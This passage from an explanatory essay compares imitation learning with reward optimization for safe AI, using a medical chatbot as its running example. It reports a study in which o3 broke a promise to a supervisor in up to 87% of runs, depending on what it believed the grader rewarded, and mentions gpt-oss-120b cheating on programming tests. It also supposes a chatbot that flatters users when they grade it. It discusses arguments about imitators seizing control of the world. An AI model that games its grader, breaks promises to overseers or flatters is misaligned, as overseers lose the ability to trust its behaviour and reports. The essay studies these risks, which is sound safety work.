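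They then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher, another played a student, and a separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They built the teacher's network so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget per conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the teacher's budget, but continuing the pattern after that used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

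A policy with a 10-nat budget can always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the policy was further from real people than from the model of them. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour. But silence was a crude strategy, and the experiment doesn't show that a policy close to the maximum reward would also be simple.

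Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models assign probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and 0% to a doctor stopping a patient's drug, the imitator gives that action zero. Its probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that it asks a person. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator, so any policy within the limit avoids whatever the demonstrator would never do.

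Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a small group of models instead where a catastrophe is possible. The imitator would also not tighten the KL limit on harms that doctors occasionally commit. But the principle suits a medical chatbot well, because referring unfamiliar cases to a doctor is a safe option that neither kind of reward provides automatically.

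### Learners with different abilities from their demonstrators

A model may be unable to copy its demonstrators. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks successfully in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Its reverse KL divergence from the person is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, if it always fails. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. A discriminator would likewise classify every slow success as the robot's.

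A small medical model could fail in a similar way. If it can't reproduce the doctors' diagnoses but can convincingly write "please make an appointment", it may resemble them most by writing that to everyone. Multiplying the discriminator's score by a verifier's score, as VARL does, wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because a slow success would get almost as little reward as a failure. The discriminator would have to ignore speed, and the developer would have to know in advance that speed doesn't matter. Christiano's own response is to go back to maximization, for example by using a preference score in which a rater judges how well an action achieves what the demonstrator intended.

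A learner more able than its demonstrators has the opposite problem, because matching limits it to their level. Christiano suggests letting a person work with an AI assistant and training the next system to imitate the pair. That raises the level the new system can reach, but the demonstrations contain the assistant's mistakes as well as the person's.

### Copying people who plan

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worries that a flexible model that predicts people's decisions well may learn to plan, because those decisions come partly from planning. It probably won't learn exactly the same planning process. A person might look only a few years ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the model might learn to plan without those limits and pursue its goals in ways no person would. Krueger is unsure how serious this is, and notes that small errors in imitating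 human planning might be harmless, or that developers could use only kinds of model that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Their main point is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. A system that did both would be easy to distinguish from a person. They argue that, because training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person, the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts that it would behave this way.

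One argument that Cohen and Hutter reject, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the part of an imitator that decides what to pay attention to might seize control of the world to predict better. They reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is made. In their view, the simplest explanation that fits its experience is that its choices don't affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to try to influence it.

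Christiano offers another argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A predictor might take seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings produce its data and will eventually insert a well-timed false observation to gain influence. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick the predictor's data from some range of possible worlds, so the predictor could explain the data more simply by assuming that the data come directly from that range, without the beings.

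These replies are reasonable, but they rely heavily on simple explanations prevailing over complex ones, and nobody has tested that in a system capable of such behaviour. They also concern supervised imitation, such as SFT, and a policy that learns by reinforcement to fool a discriminator is under different pressure. They address only extinction, and a faithful copy can still do ordinary harm. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* adds that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case an accurate imitation of them would not be either.

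### When other agents exploit a copy

A copy can match its experts perfectly and still be vulnerable to people who behave differently from those the experts dealt with. *Matching Multiple Experts* studies experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Even if the copies have the same occupancy measure as the experts, another player may gain a great deal by changing strategy, because the demonstrations don't show what the experts would do in states that their own behaviour keeps from occurring.

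Suppose doctors respond so firmly to a certain kind of false story that patients never try it. The records then contain no such conversations, and a chatbot that matches them perfectly might give a dangerous prescription to the first person who tells the story. Exact matching of states and actions recovers the experts' strategies if every state occurs in their play, but matching only the states doesn't guarantee this. In one two-player example, the imitators visit every state as often as the experts but average −1 points per step, compared with the experts' 2/3.

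The problem is more manageable if each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. The most that a player can gain by deviating is then proportional to

*n* · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where *n* is the number of players, ε is the average difference between the copies' and experts' action probabilities, and γ is the discount. For two players and a discount of 0.99, this is 20,000 · ε, while the largest possible gain is 200. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, ε has to be below 0.01 before the formula provides any reassurance.

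A preference model trained on cooperative users' conversations also lacks examples of users trying to trick the chatbot. But a developer can hire people to do this and have doctors compare the chatbot's replies, even if no doctor in the original records faced those tricks.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning against any grader may teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Such a model behaves well wherever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

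One copy of a model was trained on thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader rewards one thing and that users or the developer's leadership want the opposite. Another copy was trained on a set with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then act differently, each following what it believes the grader rewards.

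The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
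|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The version from late in training was very honest or very dishonest depending on its beliefs about what would score well. On 14 coding evaluations, where these beliefs concerned harmless matters such as single or double quotation marks, models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less. Reinforcement learning that led the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, the model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

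Højmark and colleagues trained no model against a discriminator or a preference model, so the study can't show whether either is more likely to produce reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so they caution that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

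There is reason to expect the problem with both graders, because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward. A chatbot that learned this strategy from a preference model might flatter users when it thinks users are grading and be blunt when it thinks doctors are. One that learned it from a discriminator might write like a doctor only when it expects to be compared with doctors. Refitting the discriminator stops fixed tricks from working, but anticipating the current discriminator would still earn the model reward. This may be easier in a method like RARO, where one model is both the policy and the discriminator. SFT never scores the model's own output, so it creates less incentive to learn such a strategy. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model with SFT, a refitted discriminator and a preference model, and apply the belief test to each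 at regular intervals during training.

### Conditions that favour each route

The choice depends first on which harms the raters can recognise. Suppose doctors do recognisable harm at a rate *v* and harm that the raters overlook at a rate *m*. A perfect copy of the doctors does harm at the rate *v* + *m*. A 0.1-quantilizer whose score puts every recognisable harm outside the top tenth does harm at a rate of at most 10*m*, so it is certain to be safer when recognisable harms are more than nine times as common as overlooked ones. For example, if doctors do recognisable harm in 1% of replies and overlooked harm in 0.01%, copying them does harm in 1.01% of replies and quantilizing in at most 0.1%. If both rates are 0.01%, copying does harm in 0.02% of replies, and quantilizing could do harm in as many as 0.1%, which is five times worse.

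Matching is safer when careful demonstrators avoid harms that a reward would miss, particularly if the reward also ignores rare benefits. The learner must be able to do what the demonstrators do, or it may end up like the robot that always fails. The developer also needs far more than one demonstration per expected harm. The copy's remaining errors must be small compared with the rate of harm people will tolerate. If they are larger, the total variation bound offers no protection, and the developer has to test for particular harms.

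Optimizing a preference score is safer when the demonstrators often do what raters would reject, or when the learner has to reach the demonstrators' goal by different means. The score has to stay accurate on the replies the policy moves towards, and a high correlation with expert judgement on the reference policy's replies doesn't ensure that. Capping the density ratio between the policy and the reference, or choosing the best of a few samples, limits the damage from a harm the score misses much more reliably than a KL budget of several nats. The cap should be lower when the score correlates less with expert judgement.

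If users will try to exploit the model, demonstrations from cooperative conversations are a poor guide, and preference comparisons that include deliberate attacks are more useful. In situations that neither demonstrators nor raters have covered, both methods depend on extrapolating what people would want, and asking a person is safer than relying on either.
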